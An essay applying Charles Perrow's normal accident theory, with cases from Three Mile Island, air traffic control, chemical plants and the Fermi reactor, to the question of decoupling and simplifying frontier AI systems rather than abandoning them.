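# Decoupling and simplifying frontier AI as an alternative to abandoning it

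## Perrow's account of accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

According to normal accident theory, certain technologies will sooner or later suffer serious accidents, however careful the people who run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set out the theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984; updated edition 1999). In some systems, he argued, the parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and trouble spreads faster than anyone can work out what is happening, so small failures will now and then combine into a large one. Perrow concluded that society should give up a few of these technologies, above all nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and should restrict or redesign others. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the products and organisations built around them, presents a similar choice. People could stop building it, or they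 could try to build it so that failures spread slowly and people can understand them in time to respond.

Perrow came to the subject through a paper he wrote for the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, and his theory is still easiest to understand through that accident.

### Three Mile Island

The nuclear plant at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had two loops of water. The primary loop carried heat away from the reactor core under high pressure, and the secondary loop used that heat to make steam for the turbine. On 28 March 1979 the main pumps of the secondary loop at Unit 2 stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal in the purifying equipment and set off a false signal. Emergency pumps started up as they should have, but closed valves blocked their water. Maintenance workers had shut the valves two days earlier, and a repair tag was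 hanging over one of the two lights that would have shown they were closed.

So nothing was taking heat out of the core. The reactor shut itself down, but the fuel went on giving off heat, as spent fuel does for days. Pressure in the primary loop climbed until a relief valve opened. Thirteen seconds into the accident the valve should have closed, but it stuck open. The last of the four failures was a light in the control room. It showed that the power that had opened the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut. According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account of the accident's first day, the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes some 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, more than a third of what the system held.

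In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow recounts that the same valve had failed once before at Unit 2, and that at least eleven such valves had failed at other plants. After the earlier Unit 2 failure, the control room got a cheap indicator light that showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position.

The operators then made things worse, though Perrow thought their actions were perfectly reasonable. They had no gauge for the water level in the core. They could see that the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure in the primary loop, was filling up while pressure in the core fell, and the two readings seemed to contradict each other. They had been trained to fear a completely full pressuriser, so they cut back the emergency injection of cooling water. So many alarms were going off that they had to silence some, and at one point the computer printout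 was running an hour and a half behind events. Over half the core melted, and all of it might have if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what the others had missed.

The presidential commission named inappropriate operator action as the major cause. Consultants for the nuclear regulator disagreed, and traced the human errors to poor equipment design, displays, procedures and training. Perrow went further, arguing that the operators had to decide about the cooling water before anyone could know what kind of accident they were in, and that better instructions would not have changed that. New instructions issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the experts went back to something close to the old ones.

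### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's first property is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways that are unplanned, hidden or not quickly understood. Linear interactions, by contrast, either follow the expected order of production or are at least easy to see. For example, if a crane is about to drop its load on a boiler, the problem is serious, but the operator can easily understand it.

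Proximity alone can make a system complex. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, heading up the Mississippi, scraped a sunken wreck and tore its hull where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the warm pump room, thinned, leaked along a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engine, which interacted only because they were close together.

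Common-mode connections, in which one part serves two subsystems, are more deliberate. If that part fails, both subsystems are disrupted, and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together. A chemical plant that warms one stage of its process with waste heat from another saves fuel but creates such a connection. Perrow's other marks of complexity are unfamiliar feedback loops, in which an effect alters its own cause; indirect information, like the relief valve light; and limited understanding of the process. He found limited understanding mostly in plants that transform materials by chemical reaction or nuclear fission rather than assemble them, where engineers often know what works but not why.

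Complexity in Perrow's sense is separate from size and sophistication. Building fighter aircraft is intricate but linear, while a university is complex with hardly any machinery. No system is complex throughout. *Normal Accidents* suggests that the most accident-prone systems might have 90% linear interactions, compared with 99% in safer ones. Complexity can also build up without anyone choosing it. In the 1999 edition, Perrow discussed a study of refineries by Frederick Wolf, Eli Berniker and colleagues. The largest and most complex refineries in the study were also the oldest, at about 70 years, and their owners had added, linked and replaced processes for longer than anyone working there could remember.

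Safety equipment also makes a system more complex. Perrow drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who blamed common-mode failures on complex designs and complained that every proposed fix added more components. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a piece of zirconium sheet installed at a safety committee's insistence tore loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Simplification means removing parts, functions or connections so that fewer unplanned interactions are possible. It therefore runs against the usual engineering instinct to add another layer of protection.

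The second property, coupling, is how directly and quickly a change in one part forces changes in others. Perrow judged it by asking whether a process can wait, whether its steps can be reordered, whether another method would reach the same result, and how much slack there is, meaning spare time, resources or alternatives that let people contain a failure before it spreads. A chemical reaction under way can't wait, but a university can postpone a decision, find a substitute for an absent teacher or let students take courses in another order.

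Coupling can vary widely between reactor designs that do the same job. In the Babcock & Wilcox design used at Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry within two or three minutes. In rival designs, the equivalent took 15 minutes in one case and 30 in another. The Babcock & Wilcox design was commercially attractive because it let the reactor keep running when the turbine shut down, which avoided expensive downtime.

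Designers have to think of the safeguards for a tightly coupled system in advance, while people can often improvise in a loosely coupled one. Three Mile Island was tightly coupled, but its staff could still improvise a little. They used two pumps that nobody had designed for cooling a core, and though one soon failed, the other ran for days.

Loose coupling has a drawback in that it also hinders the spread of warnings. In September 1977, the same kind of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut the cooling water, as those at Three Mile Island would. They avoided serious harm because the plant was running at about 9% of its power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then wrote a memo urging the company to warn its other customers. The memo was passed between departments, and the company sent it out only after Three Mile Island,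 nineteen months after he wrote it. Because the plants were loosely connected, the failure in Ohio did no damage in Pennsylvania, but the staff there didn't learn from it either.

### Two kinds of accident

Perrow placed each system by his own judgement on what he called the interaction/coupling chart. The horizontal axis runs from linear to complex interactions, and the vertical axis runs from loose coupling at the bottom to tight coupling at the top. The post office is linear and loosely coupled. A dam is linear and tightly coupled, so the cause of a failure is easy to see but nobody can stop the water. A university is complex and loosely coupled, so surprises keep coming but there is time to deal with them. Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and space missions are complex and tightly coupled, which puts them in the dangerous quadrant.

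In Perrow's account, complex, tightly coupled systems are prone to system accidents, or normal accidents, in which several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. In other systems, the usual accident is a component failure accident, in which one or more failures lead to harm along an anticipated path. Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable, not frequent, and compared these accidents to death, which is normal although each person dies only once. American nuclear plants were filing roughly 3,000 event reports a year. He estimated that a tenth of these described accidents rather than minor incidents, and that 5% to 10% of those accidents were system accidents. That works out to 15 to 30 system accidents a year, nearly all of them harmless to the public.

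Most of the famous disasters were not system accidents in Perrow's sense. In a 2001 encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he reviewed Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and classed none of them as true system accidents. In each case designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. He later said the same of Fukushima in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), where he reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway.

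By that standard, Three Mile Island itself looks like a doubtful example. Perrow had conceded that people throughout the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, and the Davis-Besse memo was a clear warning that went astray. Hopkins (2001) raised this objection to the theory's founding case in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*. The objection leaves Perrow with few clear examples, and it makes the claim of inevitability hard to test, because investigators can almost always find something that someone should have done. It weakens the case for redesign less. Perrow thought complexity and coupling contributed to the Fukushima disaster without causing it, and a system with more slack would give people a better chance of containing a failure that began in negligence.

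Perrow attributed much negligence to production pressure, meaning the demands of cost, speed and competition on people who also have to keep a system safe. This pressure causes more of the small failures that can interact, and it tends to reduce the slack that would have contained them.

### Who should be in charge

Perrow thought that better organisation, like better hardware, would not prevent system accidents, because a complex, tightly coupled system needs both central and local control and no organisation could provide both. Tight coupling requires central control because events move fast, the steps are fixed, and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. An operator who departs from procedure may disrupt something in another department. Complexity requires local control because the people closest to the equipment are the ones who can notice an odd combination of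 small failures, and they need the freedom to depart from the manual when it doesn't cover what they see.

In Perrow's account, a nuclear plant needs central control and local judgement at the same time, whereas a dam can manage with central control and a university with local judgement. He wrote that he and his colleagues returned to the problem repeatedly but "could not find a way to have both". At Three Mile Island, the operators broadly followed their training, and their actions uncovered the reactor core. If they had routinely overridden their training, they might have caused a different accident at another time.

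A rival school, high reliability theory, is more hopeful. *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarises its advice, which includes giving authority to the people closest to a danger, building a strong safety culture and providing redundant channels for communication and decisions. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and, according to Perrow, found high reliability theory inadequate. Engineers have criticised both schools. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, a paper from safety researchers at MIT, credits Perrow with recognising how hard the problem is but calls him unnecessarily pessimistic about what good engineering can do. Perrow did allow one way out of the dilemma, a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient.

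### What to abandon and what to keep

The interaction/coupling chart shows which systems are prone to system accidents, but Perrow bases his policy advice, including which systems society should give up, on a separate chart near the end of the book. One axis is catastrophic potential, the scale of harm a system could do if it failed badly, regardless of likelihood. It covers both component failure accidents and system accidents. The other axis is the cost of alternatives, or what it would take to get the same benefit another way.

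Perrow recommended abandoning technologies with high catastrophic potential and cheap alternatives, meaning that people should stop building and operating them. He put nuclear power and nuclear weapons in this category. He would restrict systems that are somewhat less dangerous, harder to replace, or promising enough to justify some risk. His examples were some marine transport and DNA research. He would tolerate and improve everything else.

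| System | Interaction/coupling chart | Policy chart |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Complex, tight | Abandon |
| DNA research | Complex, tight | Restrict |
| Chemical plants | Complex, tight | Tolerate and improve |
| Marine transport | Linear, tight | Restrict (some of it) |
| Mining | Complex, loose | Tolerate and improve |

Perrow places nuclear plants and chemical plants close together on his interaction/coupling chart, but he would close the nuclear plants and keep the chemical plants. He also treats shipping more strictly than chemical plants, even though he places it on the linear side. Complexity and tight coupling are therefore not sufficient reason to abandon a technology. They make system accidents inevitable, and whether people should tolerate those accidents depends on how severe they could be and what alternatives exist.

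Both are judgements, and Perrow admitted that his were impressionistic. A review of the book in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* (1985) quotes his method for assessing catastrophic potential. He excluded operators, treated more than 100 deaths among passengers and other users as a catastrophe, and gave the most attention to bystanders and future generations. He rated nuclear plants, nuclear weapons and DNA accidents worst, with possible victims in the thousands or millions. Chemical and marine accidents would normally kill hundreds.

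A system can have catastrophic potential for a long time without causing a catastrophe. After a gas leak killed thousands in Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases at American plants over 20 years that could have been as deadly. Each time, people were spared because of the wind, the time of day or the lack of people nearby.

The economic side of Perrow's argument is the weaker half, and the reviewer found it vague. In 1981, Perrow thought nuclear power would be cheap to replace because it supplied about 12% of American electricity, while other kinds of plant had more than twice that much spare capacity. Those figures apply to one country at one time. A decision to abandon nuclear power based on them could change as the alternatives become cheaper or more expensive, even if the reactors stay the same.

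Systems can move on either chart. Perrow's encyclopedia entry lists redesign and drastic scaling back, alongside abandonment, as options for those with the greatest catastrophic potential. Scaling a plant down, or moving it away from a city, lowers the harm it could do. Decoupling means changing a system so that a failure in one part reaches others more slowly, less often or not at all. Perrow's example was spent nuclear fuel. There is no engineering reason to put the storage pools on top of the reactors, where a power failure could trigger an accident in them. He believed that most systems that began in the dangerous quadrant, including air traffic control, had moved out of it, and he accepted that nuclear plants might do so in time. But in 2012 he still wanted the existing plants closed, arguing that nobody could split them into modules or decentralise them.

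## How other systems were decoupled and simplified

Perrow thought decoupling had already made some systems safer. His main remark on it in *Normal Accidents*, his best-known book, is that experience and better designs had probably removed the unsuspected interactions from many production processes and loosened their coupling. His example is air traffic control. Collins observes in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents* that Perrow doesn't dwell on decoupling, and that it looks difficult in most of the systems he examined. The advice to decouple comes mostly from two later papers.

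### Perrow's advice on redesign

Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, recommended breaking a risky system into units and monitoring what passes between them. He preferred inelegant, robust designs to elegant, sensitive ones. He also recommended building in redundancy and other safety measures from the start, because later additions cause a disproportionate share of accidents. He admitted that splitting up a system makes it less efficient and that inelegant designs offend engineers' professional standards.

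Perrow also advised organisations to give some people the explicit job of doubting and to reward staff who report errors. He thought the most important measure was a network of independent outside bodies that help investigate accidents and change the organisation. This matters more once a system is decoupled, because warnings can then get lost, as the Davis-Besse memo did.

In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (2011), Perrow applied the same thinking to computer systems. In a modular design, the parts inside each module depend heavily on one another, but the modules are largely independent and connect only through defined interfaces. Engineers can test each module alone and then test the interfaces, whereas they can test an integrated design only as a whole. An error in one module is less likely to cascade through the others, and an intruder who breaks into an application has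 a harder time reaching the core of the operating system. But Perrow noted that companies often choose integration because it can be cheaper and faster to build, avoids complicated interfaces, and duplicates fewer parts.

His evidence came from Alan MacCormack and colleagues, who measured how far a change to one software component affects the others. They compared five pairs of similar products, each with one open-source program written by people in many places and one program written by a single team at one site. The open-source programs were more loosely coupled. MacCormack's group also studied the Mozilla browser before and after a major rewrite meant to reduce its complexity, and found that the new version was even more modular than Linux. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to redesign an existing product, because they were comparing two versions of the same software. Still, the researchers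 measured how design changes spread, which is only a rough guide to how failures spread.

People can also undo decoupling. Perrow described the software that runs power stations and chemical plants as mostly custom-built, thoroughly tested and reliable. Companies then linked it to ordinary office software because managers wanted the data, so flaws in the office software could endanger the plant. By one expert's rough estimate, only about 100 people in the United States understood both kinds of system. American banks had to separate their commercial and investment businesses after the Great Depression, but from 1999 one firm could do both. According to Perrow, the riskier and more profitable investment side then came to dominate. He blamed the 2008 crisis mainly on ignored warnings and fraud, but thought tight coupling had let the failures spread.

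### Air traffic control

An aircraft in flight can't stop while people work out what has gone wrong. Air traffic control loosens the coupling by limiting which aircraft can affect one another and how many each controller has to understand.

Air traffic control starts by dividing the airspace into sectors. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the sectors are designed not to interact, and flights are also divided into phases such as takeoff and landing, cruising and arrival. A controller is responsible for the aircraft in one sector and doesn't need to follow those elsewhere. If something unexpected happens in that sector, it involves a limited number of aircraft, and one person can see them all on a screen.

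Aircraft do have to cross between sectors, and these handoffs follow strict rules. According to a rule quoted in AVweb's *Say Again? #13*, the receiving controller must issue any restrictions an aircraft needs to enter safely before accepting it. The controller must also first resolve any conflict with another aircraft's path. The handoff is a good example of Perrow's monitored link, because only aircraft pass through it and the receiving controller checks each one and can refuse it.

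The distance between aircraft gives air traffic control its slack. Under the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's *Radar Separation* rules, aircraft around an airport generally stay at least 3 miles apart within 40 miles of the radar antenna, and 5 miles apart beyond that. Between airports the usual minimum is 5 miles, rising to 10 at very high altitudes. Controllers can instead separate aircraft by height, with a standard vertical gap of 1,000 feet, according to the magazine *Flying*.

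The rule for sector boundaries shows how a designer can make two units safe without requiring them to communicate. If neighbouring controllers haven't coordinated, each keeps aircraft away from the shared boundary, by at least 1.5 miles for aircraft near the antenna and 2.5 miles for those farther away. Aircraft on opposite sides are therefore at least the required 3 or 5 miles apart, even if neither controller knows about the other's aircraft. If the neighbouring sector works without radar, the controller has to keep the full 3 or 5 miles on their own side.

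The margins also grow as information gets worse. Large aircraft leave turbulent air behind them, so the required gap between two aircraft depends on their weight. If the display shows no weight class for an aircraft on approach, the FAA requires 10 miles both in front of it and behind it. Leaving more slack where less is known is useful in any system that people only partly understand.

Finally, different kinds of traffic use different airspace. Pilots who navigate by looking out of the window fly separately from those who rely on instruments, and some corridors exclude certain flights. This simplifies the system as well as decoupling it, because it prevents whole types of encounter that would otherwise have to be managed one by one.

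This slack reduces capacity, since wider gaps mean fewer landings per hour. The FAA allows 2.5 miles between aircraft on the last 10 miles before the runway, but only under certain conditions. For example, aircraft must spend no more than 50 seconds on the runway on average, and controllers must be able to see the turnoffs from the tower. Even a 5-mile gap leaves little time to react. Two airliners flying straight at each other at 480 knots each would close it in about 19 seconds, so controllers have to act well before aircraft reach the minimum separation.

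Air traffic control keeps aircraft apart, while a national reporting scheme lets airlines share warnings that might otherwise be lost. In 1974 a TWA flight crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misread a confusing map and misinterpreted what controllers had told them. United Airlines had already warned its own pilots about the hazard through an internal reporting scheme, but TWA had no such scheme. The national scheme began in 1975. NASA supervised it because, according to Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, pilots and controllers had not supported an earlier version run by the FAA. Staff who reported incidents got immunity in all but extreme cases, and the scheme received over 4,000 reports a year, including reports of near misses.

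High reliability researchers have used air traffic control as evidence against Perrow, calling it a complex, tightly coupled system that rarely fails. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* argues instead that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it. This argument would be circular if Perrow's defenders classified every safe system as loosely coupled, since no safety record could then count against him. But sectors, handoffs and separation rules are written down, so anyone can check them without looking at the accident figures. It is less clear how far the method applies to other systems. Aircraft are already separate objects and most flights can wait on the ground, whereas the steps of a chemical reaction are much harder to separate.

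### Chemical plants

Chemical engineers have sometimes removed hazards altogether rather than just keeping them apart. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who worked on safety at the company ICI, argued for this in a 1978 article, *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. Four years earlier, an explosion at Flixborough in England had killed 28 people at a plant that made an ingredient for nylon. *Book Review Normal Accidents* (Piccard, 2011), a summary of Perrow's book for a university course, presents Flixborough as an example of production pressure. Kletz was more interested in why the plant held so much hot, flammable liquid. Each pass through the reactors converted only a small part of the liquid, and the rest was recirculated. A more efficient process would have needed far less liquid, leaving less to explode.

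Engineers call this approach inherently safer design and usually sum it up in four words: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify.

Minimising means keeping a smaller amount of dangerous material. The pesticide plant at Bhopal stored tonnes of methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped in 1984. The plant made the gas as a step towards the pesticide, and storing it was convenient but not chemically necessary. Substituting means using a less dangerous material or process. The company could have made the same pesticide without producing methyl isocyanate by combining the raw materials in a different order. This would still have left a serious hazard, because one of those raw materials, phosgene, is also a poisonous gas.

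To moderate is to use a hazardous material under milder conditions, such as diluted or at lower pressure, or to arrange the site so that an accident does less harm. The nineteenth-century DuPont gunpowder mills on the Brandywine River in Delaware were an example of the second approach. The owners accepted that they couldn't prevent explosions, so they built each mill with thick masonry walls on three sides and a thin wooden front and roof facing the river. When the powder exploded, as it often did, the blast went out over the water and the neighbouring mills survived. Piccard notes that Perrow thought this would be difficult to copy at the scale of modern plants, many of them close to cities.

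Simplifying is easier to recommend than to do. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow quotes an engineer whose plant had suffered a catastrophic failure during start-up. The operators had to reduce the pressure of the fuel gas, and they judged the effect by the temperature of the process. But if there was too little air, the extra fuel passed unburned into the next section and the temperature didn't change. The engineer wrote that a process so intermeshed that it needed "superhuman operators" should be modified. Yet in the same paper he strongly recommended adding another piece of equipment, a device to cool the steam.

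The four methods act on different factors in Perrow's argument. Simplifying lowers interactive complexity, so it should make system accidents less likely. Minimising and substituting mainly lower catastrophic potential, so they help even when nobody can predict how a system will fail, and even if Perrow is right that an accident will happen sooner or later.

They can also work against one another. A tank of material between two stages of a plant is a hazard, but it also provides slack, because the second stage can keep running for a while when the first one stops. Removing the tank reduces the harm a leak could do but tightens the coupling between the stages. That's surely worth it for a material as poisonous as methyl isocyanate, but it might not be for something fairly harmless. Keeping less on site can also mean more deliveries, which moves some of the danger from the plant to the road.

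### Can redesign rescue nuclear power?

Nicolas Dulac, Karen Marais and Nancy Leveson describe an approach close to Kletz's in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. They agree that backup equipment adds complexity and encourages people to take risks, and they consider redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers can instead remove hazards, cut unnecessary complexity, decouple the parts, or make mistakes physically difficult, for instance with connectors that fit only the right socket. They can also limit the effects of an accident without foreseeing every cause, since lifeboats are useful whatever sinks the ship.

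This is unfair to Perrow's work as a whole. He wrote that air traffic control had escaped the danger through redesign, and his 1999 article recommends much the same things as his critics. They are more convincing when they say that simpler, decoupled designs can "usually" achieve the same basic goals, because Perrow often wrote as if complexity were inherent in the technology. How much redesign can help depends on the technology, and nuclear power is a hard case.

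Some of the tight coupling in American reactors was inherited from submarine reactors, which had to be light and quick to respond. The dominant designs were scaled-up versions of these. According to Piccard, Perrow thought engineers could probably build power reactors that were somewhat simpler and slower to respond, which would give operators more time to think.

The limit is decay heat, which the radioactive products of splitting uranium go on giving off after the chain reaction stops, on much the same schedule in every power reactor. By a standard approximation, a reactor that has run for a year still produces about 1% of its full heat output an hour after shutdown, 0.5% after a day and 0.3% after three days. For a large reactor with a heat output of 3,400 megawatts, that is about 37 megawatts after an hour and more than 11 after three days. If nothing carries the heat away, the fuel eventually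 melts. Fission always makes these products, so a reactor can't avoid them the way a chemical company may be able to avoid its most dangerous ingredient by finding a different route to its product.

But engineers can change how the heat gets out. In Westinghouse's AP1000, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first certified in 2006, the emergency cooling relies on gravity, evaporation and natural circulation instead of large powered pumps. Heat from the core boils water inside a steel containment vessel. The steam condenses on the vessel's inner wall, and the water runs back down to be used again. Air flows past the outside of the vessel, and water drains over it from a tank on the roof. Westinghouse designed the system to cool the reactor for 72 hours without operator action or outside electricity, after which someone has to refill the tank.

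At Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry within two or three minutes. People facing a confusing accident in Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor should have days to understand it and bring in help. These times measure different things, but the difference is still enormous. The AP1000 is also simpler. Westinghouse says it has half as many safety-related valves as a conventional plant of similar size, and 80% less safety-related piping.

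So Perrow's critics are right that redundancy isn't the only remedy, even for nuclear power. But the AP1000 still depends on certain valves opening when they should, and its core contains about as much radioactive material as the core of any other reactor its size. Passive cooling makes a catastrophe less likely, but the worst possible accident would still be about as bad. The design therefore weakens Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable more than it weakens his case for abandoning nuclear power.

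Extra time also helps only if people use it. The US Department of Energy has promoted modern sodium-cooled reactors partly because they would give operators a "long grace period" to correct a problem. In *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016), the nuclear engineer Dave Lochbaum replied that the operators of an earlier sodium-cooled reactor, Fermi Unit 1, had months of warning and still damaged the core.

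### How a safety device melted the fuel at Fermi

The zirconium sheet that blocked the coolant at the Fermi reactor was meant to make a meltdown less dangerous. Liquid sodium entered at the bottom of the reactor vessel, where a cone-shaped guide turned it upwards into the core. Late in the project, someone pointed out that the coolant might stop completely. The core would then melt and fall onto the floor of the vessel, where enough fuel might collect to restart the chain reaction. The cone was supposed to spread the molten fuel out. Because zirconium has a high melting point, the builders covered the cone with six zirconium liners to protect it from the heat. The liners did not appear on the blueprints. According to Touran (2022), the builders installed them in 1959, four years before the reactor first ran.

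In June 1966, the sodium leaving some fuel assemblies was 20% to 25% hotter than expected. In August, it was 40% to 47% hotter. The staff suspected faulty sensors and moved some of the fuel around to check. When they raised the power again on 5 October, radiation alarms went off and they shut the reactor down. Two fuel assemblies had partly melted. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) reports that a loose liner had cut off about 97% of the coolant flowing to them.

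Investigators took a long time to find out what had happened, partly because liquid sodium is opaque. They removed one loose liner in March 1968. That November, after draining the vessel, they looked inside with a borescope, a viewing instrument, and found that a second liner was also missing. Costello (1969), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, describes the second liner as bent and flattened, apparently clinging to the underside of the core support plate. It fell when the viewing equipment touched it. Its flat surface was broader than the first liner's, so it was more likely to have blocked the flow.

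Engineers later decided that a complete loss of coolant flow, which the liners were meant for, was impossible, and they removed the remaining liners. The reactor restarted three years and nine months after the accident, according to the NRC's *Fermi* page, although Dulac, Marais and Leveson describe it as permanently disabled.

Perrow classed this as a component failure accident, not a system accident. Someone could have anticipated the path of a loose piece of metal in a stream of coolant, and Lochbaum thinks the reviewers could have prevented the accident by asking what would happen if a liner came off. The case shows that people tend to examine a safety device for the accident it is supposed to prevent and forget that it is also one more part that can fail. It doesn't show that every safeguard is self-defeating. It also complicates Perrow's advice to build safety in from the start, because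 the liners were in place years before the reactor ran but were still a late addition to a design that engineers had worked out without them.

Decoupling has a similar problem, because every split creates an interface. Two modules need an agreed way to exchange information, and each can misinterpret what the other sends. A misunderstanding between a crew and its controllers contributed to the 1974 TWA crash. Interfaces also need constant upkeep. The FAA's *JO 7110.65BB CHG 3* (July 2026), a set of amendments to the controllers' rulebook, changes the procedure for passing responsibility from one controller to the next at the same position, even though air traffic control has handled such transfers for decades.

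Adding an interface can be worthwhile if it replaces many hidden connections with one that people can watch. Splitting a system does little good if the new units must exchange so much, so quickly, that nobody can follow it. It also does little good if every unit depends on one module, because that module's failure then affects them all at once (a common-mode failure).

### Four questions to ask of any safety measure

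These cases suggest four questions for anyone who proposes to make a dangerous system safer by redesigning it:

1. **Which property of coupling or complexity does the measure change?** It might give people more time, more ways to reach the same result, fewer connections to understand or better information about the ones that remain. A measure that does none of these may still be useful, but it isn't decoupling or simplification.

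2. **What new interactions does it add?** Every part and interface can fail, and so can the people who have to watch it. At Fermi, the useful question was what the liner would do if it came loose. Designers should ask the equivalent about a safeguard that stops working, works at the wrong moment or gives a false reading.

3. **What usefulness does it cost?** The price may be fewer landings, a less efficient plant or slower software. If the price is high, people will be tempted to take the slack back. Collins gives an example from shipping: once ships had radar, captains who would have stopped or crawled through fog began to speed through it, and some of them collided. Engineers can estimate the cost, but deciding how much safety is worth paying for is a moral and political choice.

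4. **What harm stays possible?** A reactor that gives its operators three days still contains enough radioactive material for a disaster, whereas a chemical plant that has stopped storing a poison can no longer release a tankful of it.

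## Where frontier AI falls on Perrow's chart

How much frontier AI could benefit from decoupling or simplification depends on how tightly coupled and how complex it is now. Researchers have placed AI on Perrow's interaction/coupling chart several times since 2018. They agree that it is complex but disagree about its coupling, mostly because they were looking at different systems. A language model that drafts a letter for someone to read and a group of programs that trade shares unsupervised are both AI, but only the trading programs can do damage before anyone notices a mistake.

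### Earlier placements

The legal scholar Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, thought many AI applications might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. A neural network is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Maas wrote that engineers can't prove in advance how one will behave and may struggle to reconstruct a failure afterwards. It may also be unclear what a near miss would look like, so operators could lose the warnings that other industries learn from. Maas linked coupling to speed, because programs that trade shares or fight in cyberspace can act faster than a human supervisor can stop them.

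Maas made an exception for AI whose output passes through a slow human organisation. If software recommends a prison sentence, a court still has to impose it, and officials have time to look for errors. A biased recommendation can do serious harm, but it is less likely to set off a rapid chain of failures. In his account, coupling depends partly on what people connect the software to.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) turns this kind of judgement into a procedure. An analyst rates the coupling and complexity around an AI component and reads the risk of a system accident from a three-by-three grid. The analyst then repeats this for each thing the component can affect, and for different boundaries between the AI and its surroundings.

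Williams and Yampolskiy give a robot vacuum cleaner two ratings. They rate its movement around a house as medium, because a small change in the room can send it along a very different path. They rate its effect on the cleanliness of the floor as low, because dirt builds up slowly and anyone can see it. They estimated the worst damage at a few hundred dollars per robot, but later added a footnote about a similar robot that got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor. Paramedics had to free the person.

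The grid's top rating, for tight coupling and complex interactions, is "catastrophic". The label is confusing because Williams and Yampolskiy estimate damage separately, as Perrow did.

Chan (2021) also applied Perrow's theory to AI, in the workshop paper *Loss of Control*. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed AI on Perrow's chart most explicitly, in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*. They credited Chan with pointing out the harm models can do when real data differ from their training data. They added "current AI" to the chart as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems chained models together, and "future AI models" as complex and tightly coupled. They expected coupling to tighten as developers connected models to one another and to equipment such as cars. For a language model linked to a car's controls, they suggested a confirmation screen.

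Bianchi and colleagues also proposed adding two properties to Perrow's framework, incompleteness and availability. Incompleteness means that a model works only up to a certain accuracy and may fail on unfamiliar inputs. Availability means that many people can run an AI model, whereas few organisations can build a reactor. This makes redesign harder to enforce, though it doesn't make any one system more tightly coupled. The FAA can change the separation rules for all the controllers it oversees, but nobody has that kind of authority over everyone who connects a model to something.

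These researchers also meant different things by coupling. Maas emphasised speed, Bianchi and colleagues looked at whether models feed into other models, and Williams and Yampolskiy counted connections and scored time delays separately. Maas could therefore rate a single fast trading program as tightly coupled while Bianchi and colleagues rated it as loosely coupled. Perrow's own tests, whether a process can wait and whether people have another way to reach the result, come closer to what matters for safety.

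### Four systems called AI

Frontier AI's position on the chart depends on whether "the system" means a trained network, an agent with its tools, a collection of agents and services, or the developer's cycle of training, testing and release. The ratings below are judgements, as Perrow's were.

| System | Marks of complexity | Marks of coupling | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Limited understanding; indirect information about its workings | People can ignore its output, run it again or use another model | Complex, loose |
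| Agent with tools | The network's marks, plus unplanned interactions with files, websites and other software | Depends on permissions; some actions are fast and hard to undo | Complex, loose to tight |
| Many agents and services | Shared models and services; agents' outputs feed back into one another | Actions can trigger more actions with nobody in between | Complex, usually tight |
| Developer's cycle | AI helps to build and test later AI; flaws can carry over | Developers can delay or repeat steps, but competition shortens the time | Complex, fairly loose but tightening |

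A trained network is a very large set of numbers, adjusted until inputs produce useful outputs. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of these numbers. Perrow's criterion of limited understanding fits such networks well, because engineers often know that a training method works without knowing why or how far the effect extends.

Alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, illustrates the problem of indirect information. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote that such training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A good test score is therefore indirect information, like the relief valve light at Three Mile Island,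 because it shows that training worked in the test but may not show how the model will behave elsewhere. Lindsey was setting out priorities rather than reporting an experiment, and "often" allows that some training does generalize well. Still, his team can examine Claude far more closely than outsiders can.

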